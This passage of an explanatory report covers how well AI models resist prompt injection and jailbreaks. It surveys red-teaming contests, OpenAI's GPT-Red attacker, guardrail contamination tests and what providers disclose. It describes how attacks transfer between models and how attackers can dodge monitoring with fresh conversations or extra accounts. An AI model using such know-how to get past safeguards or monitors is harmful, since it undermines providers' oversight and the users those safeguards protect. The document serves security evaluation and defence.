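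Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't directly comparable with CAISI's 81%, because they count every attempt, including failed experiments, whereas the 81% is the success rate of a finished attack. Contestants still found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini in all 37. For every model, the number of successes kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

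The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, because contestants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound, though only for single-turn attacks.

After the contest, the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much more vulnerable open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. Only 44 of the replayed attacks came from successes against Opus 4.5, and its overall failure rate on the replay was 2.5%. A static test built mostly from attacks on weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable, even when people have already found ways to beat it.

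CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests particularly for models that already resist known attacks. The contests' advantage fades once the organisers save the attacks. An earlier Gray Swan contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), fed its submissions into open benchmarks, which developers can train on like any others.

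Gray Swan responds by holding new contests with new scenarios and the latest models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. A larger contest began in October. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that it offered $300,000 in prizes, with new scenarios every week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection sponsored the contest, and contestants attacked models with their guardrails switched on. A lower attack success rate in a later round would show progress only if the organisers included an older model for comparison.

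Even a large contest can miss many vulnerabilities. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained on a scale comparable to some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. The model can test an attack on its target and revise it before submitting it. On a recreated version of Gray Swan's contest, it found successful attacks in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. OpenAI keeps the model internal, so criminals can't use it, but the vulnerabilities it found already existed.

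### Tests that resemble the training data

A measured gain can also shrink because the guardrail has learned the particular attacks used in the test. Wallace and colleagues warn that models trained on a limited set of attacks can overfit to those patterns and remain vulnerable to adaptive attackers. GPT-Red is meant to provide more varied attacks for training. But once a model has trained against GPT-Red, a good score against it is weaker evidence of how the model would do against other attackers.

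Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message. The Decoder notes that about 3.8% of "stronger" prompt injections still succeeded. Gray Swan estimates that attacks on the same model succeed in 27% of scenarios within 15 tries, far more often than repeated tries at a 0.05% success rate would. The tests involve different kinds of attack, so the gap doesn't measure overfitting alone, but 0.05% is not a reliable estimate of the model's general failure rate.

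*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but did poorly on both sets.

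These drops need some correction because the two sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts. Roughly 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A filter that approved everything would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a 31-point drop unrelated to familiarity.

Young also gives each filter's accuracy on harmless and harmful prompts, which makes it possible to estimate the drop for harmful prompts alone, assuming the filters treated the ten new harmless prompts like the other harmless ones. Qwen3Guard still did much worse on the new prompts, catching about 91% of the harmful public prompts and 30% of the harmful new ones. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B did poorly on both, catching about 22% and 19%, so its overall drop of 26 points almost disappears when only harmful prompts are counted.

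The reason Qwen3Guard did so much worse is harder to identify. It may have seen the public prompts in training, but the new prompts also differ in style, since many present the request as business or research. One example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a filter may well be right to allow it. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination. A better test would add new prompts in the old style, so that only their novelty changed.

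Ordinary use can also expose a filter to inputs unlike those it was tested on. Many products search for relevant documents and add them to the user's request before the model answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding documents changed the verdicts of input filters in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the filter, and that on average 72% of the changes were for the worse. A provider that tests its filter on requests without added documents may therefore overestimate how well it works in the product.

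### What providers choose to report

Providers also choose which test to publish, which version of the system to test and which number to put first. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared what four companies had disclosed about prompt injection and found that no two matched.

Anthropic published the most data. Professional red teamers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser on 31.5% of attempts without its additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. They never succeeded when the safeguards were on and the model's reasoning mode was off. In a coding environment, an adaptive attacking program succeeded on 7.03% of attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Anthropic could accurately have reported either a 63-fold reduction from the browser test or a reduction of just over threefold from the coding test. Without safeguards, attackers hijacked the older Sonnet 4.6 on 50.7% of browser attempts,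 so Opus 4.8 improved on it only 1.6-fold.

The 0.5% figure applies to Anthropic's own browser products. Companies that build on the model through its programming interface don't get those products' safeguards automatically, so the 31.5% figure is more relevant to them.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for resisting known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, compared with 0.998 for the earlier GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose more than 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI published both scores without calling the change a regression. Google claimed increased resistance for Gemini 3 but gave no figure. Meta reported that its filters cut the success rate of attacks on a public benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%, but this measures the filters rather than a finished product.

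Companies have different products and may have good reasons to test them differently, so none of this proves that a company hid bad results. But readers can't tell whether a company never ran a test or ran it and decided not to publish the results, and a company that publishes a lot can look worse than one that publishes almost nothing. Results can also depend on the model's settings. In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning mode cut the success rate of conversational attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%.

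Outside testing reduces this freedom. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. The company earns money from private evaluations for AI developers, but it says that it pays for the public tests itself, controls the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Its prompt injection results, as given in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked first, to 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which ranked last, with up to 15 attacks allowed. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, so its model's low ranking is a small sign of independence. Google ranked first only a few months after publishing no figure for an earlier model, so a missing figure is not evidence of weak guardrails.

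### The case for imperfect guardrails

Defenders can reasonably reply that most people who misuse AI are far less skilled than the best red teamers, and the contests offer some support for this. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first Arena contest, in 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-guarded models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks on today's agents take much more technical skill, and fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. Dziemian and colleagues likewise found that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Four of the five attack families that worked across several models and scenarios each came from a single person.

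This evidence is about contestants, though, and none of these studies sampled real criminals. An unskilled attacker can also copy a skilled one or use software to carry out the attack, as in the ICML benchmark, where the attackers were ordinary commercial models. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 67% worked again on the same model but only 12% on a different one. Copying is therefore a serious threat to the system an attack was made for, at least until the provider fixes the weakness.

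Raising the number of tries an attacker needs is most valuable when someone is watching. Suppose each try succeeds with probability s, and each failed try gets the attacker banned with probability d. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

s / [s + d(1 − s)].

Without monitoring, d is zero and a patient attacker always succeeds eventually, so reducing s from 10% to 1% only delays the attacker. If a failed try leads to a ban 10% of the time, the same reduction lowers the attacker's chance of ever succeeding from 53% to 9%, even though neither the guardrail nor the monitor is close to perfect. But an attacker who can open ten accounts would still have a 62% chance, so the provider also has to make new accounts hard to get.

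The ICML benchmark provides some evidence that models resist attacks better when they can notice repeated attempts. When the defending model could remember earlier rounds, the same attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%. A real attacker could avoid this by starting a new conversation each time, unless the provider links conversations from the same account. Simple measures can also work against an adaptive attacker. In six scenarios, adding one paragraph that told the model to distrust later text contradicting the main material reduced the success rate from 41% to 26%. The paragraph stopped every attack in two of the scenarios and made no difference in another, which involved protecting a password.

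Adding layers of safeguards cut the attack success rate against Anthropic's browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%, the largest measured effect of layering here. The result would be more convincing with details of how long the red teamers had practised against the safeguards. Even a 0.5% success rate can be too high for an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day.

When the contest attacks were replayed, those that beat the weakest models hardly ever worked on Claude Opus 4.5. This also gives monitoring an unexpected advantage. Attackers can practise unseen on an open model running on their own computers, but to find an attack that worked on Opus 4.5, they would probably have had to practise on Opus 4.5 itself, where Anthropic could watch for repeated failures.
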